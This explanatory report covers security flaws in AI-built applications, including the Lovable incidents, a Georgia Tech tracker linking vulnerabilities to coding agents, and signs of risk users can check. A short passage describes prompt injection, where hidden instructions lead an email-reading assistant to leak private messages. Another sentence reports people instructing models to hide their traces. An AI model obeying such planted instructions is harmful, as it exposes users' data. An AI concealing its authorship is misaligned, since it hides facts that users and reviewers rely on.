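In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in one education application hosted on Lovable. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes the worst of them as a login check that worked backwards. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
if (loggedIn) refuse()
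else showRecords()
```

The check refused logged-in users and gave full access to everyone else. Unlike a missing database rule, this was a mistake in a check that someone had written. It should also have been easier to notice, since a single attempt to use the affected function from a real account would probably have been refused.

The application exposed 18,697 user records, which is the number strangers could reach, not the number known to have been stolen. The records included 4,538 student accounts, some from UC Berkeley and UC Davis, and some of the users were probably children. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, strangers could also delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk emails and open students' submitted work.

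The flaw was fairly clearly in the generated code itself. Lovable had featured the application on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views, but neither its popularity nor the platform's endorsement meant anyone had checked its security.

TechRadar's headline is misleading because Khan found careless access checks, not malware, which is software written to do harm. The article's figure of 170 vulnerable sites out of 1,645 comes from Palmer's scan almost a year earlier.

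### Lovable's own leak in April 2026

Two months later, an anonymous Lovable user reported being able to open other people's projects. According to Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach*, the user downloaded the source code of someone else's website and read a project's full chat history with the AI, including people's names, email addresses and dates of birth.

Lovable first replied that it "did not suffer a data breach" and that its documentation had failed to explain what "public" meant. CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* reproduces that statement and a later one, in which the company conceded that pointing to the documentation had not been enough. Lovable maintained that it showed the code of public projects intentionally.

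Lovable originally made the chats in public projects public too. Many users thought only their finished application would be visible, so by December 2025 Lovable had made projects and chats private by default. In February 2026, while reorganising the permissions in its own systems, it "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects", according to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data*. The Next Web reports that the exposure lasted 48 days. Lovable reversed the change once it learned of the problem.

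The leak is weak evidence of the "vibe coding security crisis" in The Next Web's headline, because the fault was in Lovable's own platform and not in the applications its AI had written for customers. Lovable's engineers may well have used AI to write the permissions change, but the company's account of the error doesn't establish that, and companies made such mistakes long before coding agents existed. The leak is relevant to whether people should trust Lovable with what they type into it, but it is little evidence of how secure AI-written code is. The same is true of the applications that Axios found exposed because a platform made them public by default.

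Some later reports confuse the two Lovable incidents of 2026. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes the 16 flaws in the education application and says Lovable has since fixed them. But it links to Lovable's response to the April leak, which had a different cause and exposed different data. The link is therefore poor evidence that anyone fixed the education application.

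### How Vibe Security Radar traces a flaw to an AI

These cases became known because someone happened to look at a particular site. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have tried to search more systematically with Vibe Security Radar, a tracker that scans public vulnerability records for flaws that AI coding tools introduced.

Suppose a record describes SQL injection in an open-source program. The tracker first finds the commit that fixed the flaw. The fix might replace line 40 of a file, where the old code pasted a visitor's text into a database command. Git, which most projects use to store their history, can show which earlier commit last changed line 40. The tracker then checks that earlier commit for signs of AI, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a coding agent's email address.

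An AI tool's signature on the earlier commit doesn't prove that the AI introduced the flaw. If a person wrote the unsafe command in 2024 and an agent only changed its indentation in 2026, Git would name the agent's commit. The tracker therefore uses a language model to examine the fix and judge whether the signed commit introduced the flaw. The tracker's code page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, puts the precision of this first screening at about 80%, so roughly one in five of the cases that pass would be wrong. A second model, which can search the software project's history, then investigates the cases that pass.

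This kind of tracing works best when the fix replaces a faulty line. If a fix only adds a missing access check, there is no faulty line to look up, so the tracer has to rely on the surrounding code. That could make it harder to trace broken access control, the most common category in the audit of 200 AI-built applications.

The tracker's public dashboard lists 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high severity. Georgia Tech's April 2026 announcement, *Bad Vibes*, gives a total of 74. The monthly figures in the table come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* and also add up to 74.

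| Period | AI-linked vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2025 | about 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026 | 35 |

OpenClaw, an AI personal assistant, accounts for much of the steep increase. It makes up about 20 of the 74 cases and half of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard. In one OpenClaw case, an owner could restrict the assistant to people on an approved list, but an empty list let in everyone instead of no one. OpenClaw has had more than 300 security advisories, so many people are evidently looking for flaws in it. Part of the rise in March may be due to that attention rather than worse code.

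More AI-written code would also produce more cases, even if its vulnerability rate stayed the same. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in a recent month.

The tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories by then and located the fix for 24% of them. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 it could trace. The gap between this 0.7% and the 4% of commits doesn't show that Claude Code is unusually safe. Many flaws go unnoticed for years, so a large share of the advisories from 2025 and 2026 must concern code that people wrote before coding agents were common. The tracker also misses AI code that has no signature.

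Zhao estimates that the true number of cases in open-source software is five to ten times what the tracker detects, or roughly 400 to 700. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which relies heavily on vibe coding but whose developers have removed most traces of the AI tools. The estimate is rough and sensitive to that one project. If AI had introduced most of OpenClaw's 300 flaws, OpenClaw alone would account for around half of the estimated total. Nobody has shown that other projects hide their AI code to the same degree.

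Zhao also told Georgia Tech that the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches", but the tracker doesn't measure whether they do. A CVE records that a flaw existed, and the person who reported it was often the first to find it.

### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Claude Code appears in more of the tracker's cases than any other tool. Zhao says this is mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while the suggestions GitHub Copilot offers as a programmer types leave no trace.

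If two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, but the first signs 90% of its commits and the second signs 5%, the tracker can find 90 cases for the first and five for the second. The first tool then looks 18 times as dangerous. A company could improve its tool's ranking by removing the signature, which would make the code no safer and its flaws harder to trace.

A signature is also a crude measure of authorship. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of coding agents' part in security fixes, a signature is evidence that an agent took part in a commit. It doesn't show which lines the agent wrote or whether a person dictated the faulty part. Some projects contain only an agent's settings file, which is weaker evidence because it shows that someone set up the tool but not that the tool wrote any particular change.

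Georgia Tech's team hopes to recognise AI code by its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tests the idea by removing the signatures from commits by five agents and checking whether detectors can still tell them from human commits, in projects the detectors haven't seen. The study stresses that a detector has to work when agent commits are as common as they are in practice. For example, if 40 of every 1,000 commits came from agents and a detector classified 95% of both kinds correctly, it would find 38 of the 40 agent commits but also flag 48 of the 960 human ones. More than half of the commits it attributed to AI would be human work.

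This problem would be smaller in some projects, where agents are common. But style also changes with each new model, and developers edit the agents' code. Until such detectors prove reliable, a ranking of tools by CVE count mainly reflects which tools identify themselves and how many people use them.

### Why incidents don't give a vulnerability rate

Flaws in the Lovable sites, Moltbook and the education application, all built with AI, exposed people's data to strangers. Editing a request was enough to get into the Lovable sites and Moltbook, and the education application gave full access to anyone who hadn't logged in. Real people's addresses, debts and private messages were accessible, which a scanner's finding alone can't show. The people known to have read the data were mostly researchers who then reported the flaw, so the cases are better evidence of exposure than of theft.

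The breach rate for AI-built applications can't be calculated because nobody knows how many breaches have occurred or how many such applications exist. Suppose 20 breaches are publicly known among 200,000 applications. If one breach in ten becomes public, there were 200 breaches and the rate is 0.1%. If only one in a thousand does, there were 20,000 and the rate is 10%. The number of applications is just as uncertain, and if it were two million, both rates would be ten times lower.

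Many breaches probably go unnoticed. Copying a table through a public key damages nothing, and the request looks much like the application's own requests. An owner who never checks the database's logs would have no reason to suspect anything.

The known cases are also not a representative sample. Moltbook was in the news, Lovable had promoted the education application, and Palmer took his 1,645 sites from a showcase. Researchers look at prominent applications first, so a small shop's ordering page might stay exposed for years without anyone reporting it. Obscurity is only weak protection, though, because a criminal could run a script like Palmer's, which had gone through all 1,645 home pages by the day after he found the first flaw.

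The incidents cannot show whether AI-built applications leak more often than others. Human developers also forget to set database access rules, but reporters would cover such a case as an ordinary data leak, so it would not appear in a list of vibe coding incidents.

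## Whether users should avoid all AI-built software

Some people recommend that users stop using AI-built software, and someone who has read about Moltbook or the open Lovable databases could reasonably decide to do so. But most organisations that ban AI-written code are setting rules for what they host or accept, not advising the public on what to use.

### Who recommends avoiding it

DeFAANGed's personal blog post *Some lovely people are curating alternatives to AI-infested "slopware"* suggests that any "sensible human" might want protection from bugs and security problems by "avoiding software that incorporates AI-generated code". It links to lists of open-source projects that use AI and projects that don't.

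One such list was OpenSlopware. According to *Collaborative project to document AI-contaminated FOSS*, its creator took it down after harassment from AI enthusiasts, but other people maintain copies. A pull request from a coding agent could put a project on the list, so a listing didn't mean that AI had written most of the code or that nobody had reviewed it. The *Slopfree Software Index* lists projects and organisations that refuse AI-written contributions, such as the operating systems Gentoo and NetBSD.

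In May 2026, Flathub, the main store for Linux applications in the Flatpak format, tightened its rules to ban applications "containing AI-generated or AI-assisted code", according to OMG! Ubuntu's *Flathub bans AI coded apps* (2026). GamingOnLinux's *Flathub moves to ban nearly all apps and submissions* (2026) reports that the policy also covers the paperwork for submitting an application. Flathub exempts applications already in the store and may make exceptions for "mature, well-maintained projects".

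Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts open-source code, voted in July 2026 to prohibit projects written mostly by AI. The vote was 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* objects that projects with one developer and hardly any users take up as much storage and computing as large community projects. It says that a type of drive Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700. It also raises concerns about copyright licences and trust between contributors, but it doesn't give security flaws as a reason, so the vote is poor evidence that AI-written software is dangerous to use.

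No security agency or consumer organisation seems to tell the public to avoid all AI-written software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closest in March 2026, when it wrote that AI-generated code poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. It was warning organisations that might build their own replacements for software they now rent. The same post, quoted by Computer Weekly, also described "glimpses of a new paradigm", and the NCSC asked for more automated review and testing rather than a ban.

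Other advice to users is conditional. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, said in September 2026 that "just because it's vibe coded, it doesn't mean it's dangerous", and that being listed in an app store doesn't make an app safe either. In CQUniversity's *‘Vibe coding’ is fun and easy, but there’s a major catch*, Australian academics recommend vibe coding for experiments and personal tools, but say applications that handle personal information or money need careful testing whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Veracode also argues against "blanket restriction", but its advice is for companies, which would need scanners like the ones it sells.

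### Authorship and review

Advice to "avoid AI-built software" could mean avoiding software that contains a lot of AI-written code. It could also mean avoiding applications that nobody has reviewed and whose builders couldn't check the code themselves.

The authorship rule covers far more software. AI writes most of the new code at Google and Anthropic and, according to Veracode, about half of the code committed in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. Mawson reports that about 90% of the professional developers in JetBrains' 2026 survey used coding agents at least once a week. DeFAANGed recommends assuming that every major corporation now uses AI to write code. A user who made that assumption and followed the rule would have to give up most commercial software, probably including her phone's operating system and her bank's app.

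How much software a user would have to avoid depends on how much AI-written code makes a program "AI-built." Suppose a company has a program of ten million lines, all written by people, and adds another million in a year. If AI writes 75% of the new lines, it has still written only about 7% of the whole program. A small application started last month, however, could be entirely AI-written.

The table applies both rules to some typical cases.

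| Software | Authorship rule | Review rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large company's product, new code mostly by AI and reviewed by engineers | Avoid, if new code counts | Allow |
| Experienced developer's application, written by an agent and reviewed | Avoid | Allow |
| Shop owner's vibe-coded ordering page | Avoid | Avoid |
| The same page after a competent security test and repairs | Avoid | Allow |
| Beginner's hand-written site that nobody has reviewed | Allow | Avoid |

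The last row shows that the review rule applies whether or not AI wrote the code. A beginner who writes a login page by hand can build an SQL command from the visitor's text just as a model can, and may be no better at spotting the problem.

Flathub and Codeberg base their rules on whether AI wrote the code, but their exceptions come close to the review rule because they favour projects where somebody is probably paying attention to the code. Flathub may accept AI-written code from mature, well-maintained projects. Codeberg says its ban is unlikely to affect projects with an active community that looks after the software, or those with a long history before language models.

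### The case for a blanket rule

Users can't inspect the software themselves. A website's visitors never receive the code that runs on its server, so even a professional programmer has to judge the site from outside.

The flaws that auditors find are often severe. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found an average of 3.9 high or critical flaws per application. A user has little reason to assume that an unfamiliar vibe-coded application is one of the few without a flaw.

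Some people who build AI tools share the concern. In The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026), two engineers who built the core of the AI agent behind OpenClaw warn about "vibe slop". They blame coders who prompt an AI instead of designing and testing a system, so their complaint is more about missing review than about AI writing the code.

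A simple rule can also prevent more bad choices than a more accurate one that people rarely follow. Suppose a careful assessment would steer users away from 80% of dangerous applications, but they do it only 25% of the time. It would prevent 20% of the bad choices. A crude rule that catches half of the dangerous applications would prevent 40% if people followed it 80% of the time.

Many vibe-coded applications, such as recipe planners and to-do lists, are easy to replace, so a user who skips one gives up very little. Even weak evidence of danger can then be enough reason to avoid one, provided that the replacement is safer.

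### Hidden authorship and uncertain alternatives

Users often can't tell who or what wrote an application. Codeberg reports that some people instruct their models to hide their traces, while others are falsely accused of using AI. In *Codeberg Divides*, Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the web framework Flask, writes that he could not say what percentage of his recent projects he wrote himself. He calls Codeberg's rule vague and hard to enforce, and would prefer either a complete ban on AI or specific rules against spam and excessive use of resources.

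If a program's developer can't apply the authorship rule, its users are unlikely to be able to. They can avoid only the applications whose owners disclose that they used AI. Suppose 60 of 100 applications are AI-built and 20 of those say so. Skipping the 20 leaves 80, of which 40 are AI-built, so the user's chance of picking one falls only from 60% to 50%. Owners who disclose AI use also lose customers to those who don't. Lists of projects that forbid AI code don't solve this, because a contributor may still submit some without mentioning it.

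No study has audited AI-built and human-built applications by the same method, so it is also unclear whether human-built replacements would be safer. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described manually produced software as "consistently vulnerable" in the speech that accompanied the agency's warning, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*. NCSC research cited by ITPro found that the number of defects per line had stayed broadly the same, while the amount of code in systems doubled every 42 months. At that pace, total defects grow by about 22% a year.

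Choosing software by whether AI wrote it can even make a user less safe. A program abandoned by its only developer in 2022 contains no code from today's agents, but nobody is fixing its flaws. OSnews suspected that people were considering a move from rsync, a widely used file-copying program, to the alternative openrsync after AI-assisted changes to rsync. Whether switching would make them safer depends on which program has fewer serious flaws and whose flaws are fixed faster, and the authorship of recent changes is a poor guide to either.

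When AI writes most of a company's new code, the company's next security update will probably include AI-written code. A user who refuses the update for that reason keeps the flaw it fixes, which attackers may already know about.

### Expected harm for two applications

A flaw matters to a user only if someone can reach it, someone does exploit it, and she loses something as a result. Her expected harm can be written as:

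`expected harm = chance of a reachable flaw × chance of exploitation × loss`

The table compares two hypothetical vibe-coded websites. One is a recipe planner that has no accounts and stores nothing about its visitors. The other is a health tracker that stores names, diagnoses and medication. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| | Recipe planner | Health tracker |
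|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reachable flaw | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that someone exploits it within a year | 1% | 3% |
| Average loss to the user | $5 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $0.03 | $36 |

For the health tracker, 60% is close to the share of audited applications with broken access control (64%), the kind of flaw most likely to expose its records. The audit's 91% would be the wrong figure because it includes flaws that wouldn't affect this user's data. For the recipe planner, 60% is probably too high, since a site without accounts has no customer records to protect. Because both estimates use 60%, the other two factors alone make the expected harm 1,200 times as high for the health tracker.

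If a well-reviewed competitor has half the chance of a reachable flaw, switching would save the health tracker's user $18 a year and the recipe planner's user 1.5 cents. The recipe planner's user should keep the vibe-coded app if she likes it even slightly better. If the competitor is just as likely to have a flaw, neither user gains any security by switching.

How much a user can lose depends on what the application can access, which may be more than she types into it. Adobe's *3 Risk Checks for Developers Before Vibe Code Becomes a Production Problem* (2026) grades vibe-coded plugins by that access. Plugins that handle passwords, payments or sensitive customer data are high risk, and those with access to files or unrestricted access to the internet are medium risk. The safest plugins run offline and use no real data. By this standard, a recipe planner that a user installs and allows to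 read her files is riskier than one she opens in a browser.

The expected harm would also be higher if the planner required a login and the user chose the same password as for her email, because a thief could try it on her email account. If the average loss were $500 instead of $5, the expected harm would rise from three cents to $3.

An average in dollars leaves out part of the loss. A person can replace a stolen card but can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. Someone who would lose her job if her employer saw the diagnosis may reasonably value the loss at far more than $2,000.

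### How often attackers exploit flaws

The chance of exploitation is the least certain of the three factors. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly between October 2024 and November 2025. In 31% of those breaches, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 13% for stolen or misused credentials.

The 31% is the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, so it can't give the chance that an attacker will exploit a vulnerability in the health tracker. Of 1,000 breaches, about 310 would have begun this way. That would be 1% of the vulnerabilities if the organisations involved had 31,000 between them, but 0.01% if they had 3.1 million.

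Verizon's definitions also exclude some of the most common problems in vibe-coded applications. Verizon counts a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data, so an open database that nobody is known to have read doesn't qualify. The 31% leaves out breaches that Verizon classes as errors, a category that includes misconfigured systems. If an owner forgets to set the database's access rules and a stranger copies the customer table, Verizon might well class the breach as an error rather than an exploited vulnerability.

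Verizon recorded 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, 26% of which began with an exploited vulnerability. Its data come from sources such as incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. Someone running a vibe-coded application from home is unlikely to contact any of them and may never notice a breach, so the breach rate for such applications could be higher or lower than for small businesses.

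Attackers also have plenty of time to exploit known flaws. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Most of these organisations have someone responsible for repairs, which a vibe-coded application may not have.

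### Whether AI makes small sites cheaper to attack

Small sites used to have some protection because they were hardly worth a skilled attacker's time. Suppose examining a site costs a criminal $500 in labour and its records would sell for $100. He would leave it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $10, attacking the same site becomes profitable, even though its code and data have not changed.

There is good evidence that attackers use AI, but less evidence that AI has made small sites easier targets. Verizon found that attackers use it to choose victims, break in and write malicious software, and that the median attacker used it for 15 documented techniques. Most of the malicious software they developed with AI used well-known methods, and under 2.5% of cases involved rare ones. But well-known methods are enough to exploit a missing access check on a vibe-coded site.

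Verizon claims in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that AI has cut the time to an attack from months to hours. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers think the rise in exploited vulnerabilities has more to do with organisations falling behind on repairs than with AI. They expect newer models to make the problem worse. Their data end in November 2025, before any 2026 models were released.

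The audit of 200 live applications gives a better idea of the effort involved. Its AI auditors used about 128 hours of computing time in total, or 39 minutes per application for four separate audits. They had the source code, which an attacker often doesn't, and researchers then spent more time confirming the results. An attacker could skip most of that confirmation because he needs only one working flaw and can ignore false alarms elsewhere. Examining a small open-source application therefore probably takes much less effort than it used to. Nobody seems to have measured whether attacks on such applications have risen as a result.

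The health tracker is still the riskier of the two websites despite this uncertainty. Even if someone were certain to exploit a flaw in the recipe planner, its expected harm would be only $3 a year with the other assumptions unchanged. The health tracker's expected harm exceeds that once its chance of exploitation passes 0.25%. Cheaper attacks make caution with sensitive data more important, but they don't make a recipe planner without accounts much more dangerous.

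### A narrower rule

The evidence supports withholding sensitive data, and access to important accounts or files, from an application unless there is good reason to believe that someone competent has checked its security. Sensitive data include health and financial records, identity documents, private messages and other people's personal details.

Under this rule, users can use the vibe-coded recipe planner but should avoid the health tracker if its builder can't read code and nobody else has tested it. They should also avoid a health tracker that a beginner wrote by hand, but can use one written largely by AI at a company whose engineers review and test the code.

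There is little doubt that a leak of medical records does more harm than a leak of recipes, but the evidence for the part of the rule about review is weaker. In *SWE-chat*, vibe-coded changes had far more new scanner findings than other changes, but the projects may have differed in other ways. Review also misses a lot, even in large, established projects such as Firefox.

The rule deliberately requires evidence of security before a user trusts an application. A user who finds no information about who built a health tracker or how they tested it should keep her records out of it, even though it may be secure. If she avoids a secure tracker, she loses only the use of it, but trusting an insecure one could permanently expose her medical history.

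Users can't always choose their software, though. A patient can't choose her clinic's booking system, and the students in the exposed education application may have had no say in whether their school used it. In those cases the clinic or school has to apply the rule, and it can demand evidence that an individual user wouldn't get, such as the results of an independent security test.

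## Signs of risk that an end user can see

Someone choosing an application for personal use has to go by what they can see, whereas a clinic can ask a supplier for security test results. Most flaws are hidden from users. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports that 53% of the vulnerabilities in the audit of 200 AI-built applications were in code that runs on the server, which visitors never receive. For broken access control, the share was 77%.

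An end user has to rely on indirect signs. A warning sign is useful if a non-expert can recognise it and it is more common in flawed applications than in sound ones. Its usefulness also depends on how easily the maker could fake or remove it, and on which flaws it would not reveal.

WeLiveSecurity lists five common mistakes in vibe-coded applications: secret keys left in the code, missing checks on input and access, settings that make information public by default, weak encryption, and no limit on password guesses. A user can check whether her profile is public by opening its address in a private browser window, where she isn't logged in. Her browser warns her if the connection is unencrypted, though an encrypted connection doesn't show how the site stores her data. She would not notice the other three mistakes in normal use.

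If a user clicks "forgotten password" and the site emails her the old password, that is close to proof of a security flaw, because the site must have stored the password in a form that can be turned back into readable text. A well-built site keeps only a scrambled version that it can't reverse, so it can only let her choose a new password. A site that handles passwords properly may still have other flaws.

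### Traces of AI authorship

Some AI app builders put a badge on the page or publish applications under their own web domain, and anyone can spot these. On a computer, a visitor can also open the page's source from the browser menu and search for `<meta name="author" content="Lovable" />`, the line that researchers used to find Lovable projects. If the application's code is public on GitHub, its history may include notes such as "Generated with Claude Code".

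An owner can hide all of these traces by buying her own web address, deleting the line from the page or keeping the code private, so finding none shows very little. Finding one is fairly good evidence that somebody used the tool, because few owners would have a reason to fake it.

Even a genuine trace can make the AI's role look larger than it was. Only about a quarter of the substantial GitHub projects that the audit team found through such traces met its definition of an AI-built application. Some of the others may have been built by agents that didn't sign their commits, but many were probably ordinary projects whose developers used an agent for part of the work. Users also can't tell from these traces whether a competent person reviewed the code.

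### How much a badge adds

Suppose that 91% of applications with a builder's badge have at least one vulnerability, the rate in the audit. Whether that is a good reason to avoid them depends on the rate among similar applications without a badge, which nobody has measured. The table compares 100 applications with a badge to 100 without, assuming a rate of either 50% or 85% for those without.

| | 50% without a badge | 85% without a badge |
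|---|---|---|
| Flawed applications with a badge | 91 | 91 |
| Flawed applications without a badge | 50 | 85 |
| Share of all flawed applications that have a badge | 65% | 52% |
| Share of all flawless applications that have a badge | 15% | 38% |
| Fall in risk from choosing one without a badge | 41 points | 6 points |

If 50% of applications without a badge are flawed, the badge is a useful warning, and a user avoids one flawed application for every two or three badged ones she replaces with unbadged ones. If 85% are flawed, she has to replace about 17 to avoid one. If 95% were flawed, badged applications would be slightly safer than unbadged ones.

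The badge is less informative if some owners remove it from AI-built applications. Suppose human-built applications have a vulnerability rate of 50%, but half of the applications without a badge are AI-built and have the same 91% rate as those with one. The overall rate for applications without a badge is then 70.5%, and the gap shrinks from 41 percentage points to 20.5.

### The maker's identity and record

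ESET's checklist on WeLiveSecurity starts with who the developer is, then covers what the application requests from the user. The table breaks this advice into separate checks.

| Check | Can a non-expert see it? | Does it track flaws? | Can it be faked? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate company | Usually | Indirectly | Yes, with a real firm's name | Mistakes by honest companies |
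| Years in business | Usually | Indirectly | With some effort | Careless new products from old firms |
| Good reviews | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Flaws that users don't notice |
| Complaints about security | Yes | Yes, if specific | Yes, by a rival | Flaws nobody has reported |
| Sudden popularity | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Flaws in obscure applications |
| Support channel | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Whether anyone fixes problems |
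| Permissions requested | Yes | No, but they affect the possible harm | Hardly, on a phone | Data the user types in |

A company's name on an application is good evidence only if the company made the application. *App store scams*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes bogus apps in Apple's App Store that posed as VPNs, services that route a user's internet traffic through another server. It also describes a firm whose identity had been misused. Apple removed the apps after Which? got in touch. A user can guard against impostors by following the link to the app from the company's own website.

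Which? also advises avoiding any app without a privacy policy or terms and conditions. A missing policy is a reasonable warning sign, but having one is little evidence that an app is secure, because a chatbot can write a convincing policy in seconds.

Reviewers can report spam, lost data or a stranger's records on their screen, but they can't see whether anyone can query the app's database. Oklahoma State University recommends reading the middling and low reviews, which tend to be more specific, and checking when the maker last updated the app. A recent update suggests that someone still maintains the app, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a security flaw.

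The warning about apps that suddenly become popular fits Moltbook, but one famous case isn't enough to show that such apps tend to have more flaws. A large audience isn't a sign of safety either, since the exposed education application also had one.

A dedicated address for reporting vulnerabilities is a better sign than an ordinary support form, because it suggests that the maker expects such reports and may act on them. It could shorten the time flaws stay unfixed, though it doesn't make them less likely. A user can also ask the maker who tested the application's security and when. A maker who has paid for a test should be able to answer easily.

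The strongest sign a maker can offer is a published audit by a named independent tester. It should be recent and cover what users can do after logging in, since one customer might be able to open another's records. The user can check the tester's website to confirm that the audit is real. Even a thorough audit can't cover code added afterwards, which matters a great deal if an agent rewrites parts of the application every week.

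### Seals and security scores

Some websites display a seal from an outside organisation that has supposedly checked them. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular sites, using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor for spam, spyware, scams and similar problems. Of the 924 sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier at the time, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

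Seals may attract untrustworthy sites, which can have more to gain from them than respected sites do. Economists call this adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, while 3.4% of those certified in January 2006 did.

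TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding when an early version came out, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, they don't explain why sites with the seal failed more often than sites without it.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal, had stricter requirements, and only three of its 287 sites (1.0%) failed. Edelman considers the seal a positive sign of limited value. But with so few sites, chance would produce three or fewer failures about 7% of the time even if the seal made no difference. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and the tests measured bad conduct more than careless code.

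*Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten providers of website seals that promise security. Most providers scanned their customers' sites automatically from outside. The researchers built an online shop with known vulnerabilities, and the best scanner found fewer than half of them. Only two providers offered to scan the part of a site behind the login, so the others could not have detected a flaw that let one logged-in user open another's invoice.

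The researchers also paired 2,238 sites with a seal with sites of the same type and similar popularity without one. The sites with seals had no better standard protections, such as those against cross-site request forgery. The operators of nine sites with seals permitted a manual attack, and the researchers found serious flaws in most of those sites in less than a working day. Nine is a small sample, and scanners have probably improved since 2014.

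Most of the seals disappeared if a site's owner failed to fix a known flaw in time. To a visitor, the site then looked the same as one that had never had a seal. But an attacker who monitored many sites could identify the vulnerable ones by checking which seals had disappeared.

For open-source software, users can see a more detailed sign of risk in OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that rates GitHub projects on 18 security practices, such as whether developers review each other's changes. According to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), each practice gets from 0 to 10 points, and the overall score is an average weighted by risk, with weights from 2.5 for low-risk practices to 10 for critical ones. A project with full marks for one critical practice and none for one low-risk practice would score (10 × 10 + 0 × 2.5) / 12.5 = 8 on those two, or 2 if the marks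 were reversed. The tool leaves out any practice it can't assess, so two projects with the same score may have passed different checks.

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) notes that the Scorecard measures security practices rather than flaws, and only practices that a program can detect automatically. An agent could easily add a security policy that the project's owner has never read. Comparing scores with recorded vulnerabilities is also difficult, because a well-run project may attract more reports than one nobody examines. The main drawback for an ordinary user is that applications with private code have no score.

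### Permissions, privacy labels and app stores

Users can often judge what an app could expose more reliably than how well it was built. A phone asks the user before it gives an app her location or contacts, and the app can't easily get around a refusal. *How to check the legitimacy of Android apps* (Lee, 2026) repeats a common rule that a request is suspicious if no feature needs it, such as a solitaire game asking for the microphone. The rule doesn't detect flaws, so a health tracker that has good reason to ask for medical details may still leak them.

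AI assistants call for particular caution. WeLiveSecurity warns of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages or other content that an assistant processes. If the assistant can read the user's email, a hidden instruction might cause it to pass on private messages.

Privacy labels in app stores list the data an app collects, so accurate labels would be a convenient guide to possible exposure. Apple told users that it had not verified what developers entered. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps, recorded which data they sent, and found that 3,423 (67%) did not match their labels. Most of these labels omitted some data or the purpose of collecting it. The researchers chose apps partly because they handled sensitive data or had labels that conflicted with their privacy policies, so the rate for the whole App Store may differ.

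Many developers seem not to know what their apps collect. Flurry, which supplies code for analysing how people use an app, collected precise locations through 76 of the apps. In its instructions for filling in Apple's privacy label, the company did not tell developers to declare location. Someone who has never read their application's code is even less likely to catch such an omission.

*AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found 64 that sent data despite being explicitly labeled as not collecting it.

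*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the Google store labels of 6,051 Android apps with the developers' privacy policies. About a third of the statements disagreed, and over 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch. The second figure is less informative than it looks because each app had 28 possible comparisons (14 types of data, each collected or shared), and a language model extracted the policies' contents with some errors. If only 5% of the comparisons were wrong, independently of each other, 76% of apps would show a false mismatch even if every label were correct. The study also did not check what the apps actually sent, so a label and a policy that match could both be false.

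*PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. An app's label can warn a user about data the developer admits to collecting, but the list may be incomplete.

People respond to privacy labels and security seals, whether or not they are accurate. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites evidence that demand for an app falls when its privacy label lists sensitive data, and providers of security seals advertise sales increases of 5–20%. An honest developer may therefore lose customers to a dishonest or careless one, and an owner who discloses AI use may lose them too. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) describes interviews with 24 iPhone users, who found privacy labels useful, although many did not trust them.

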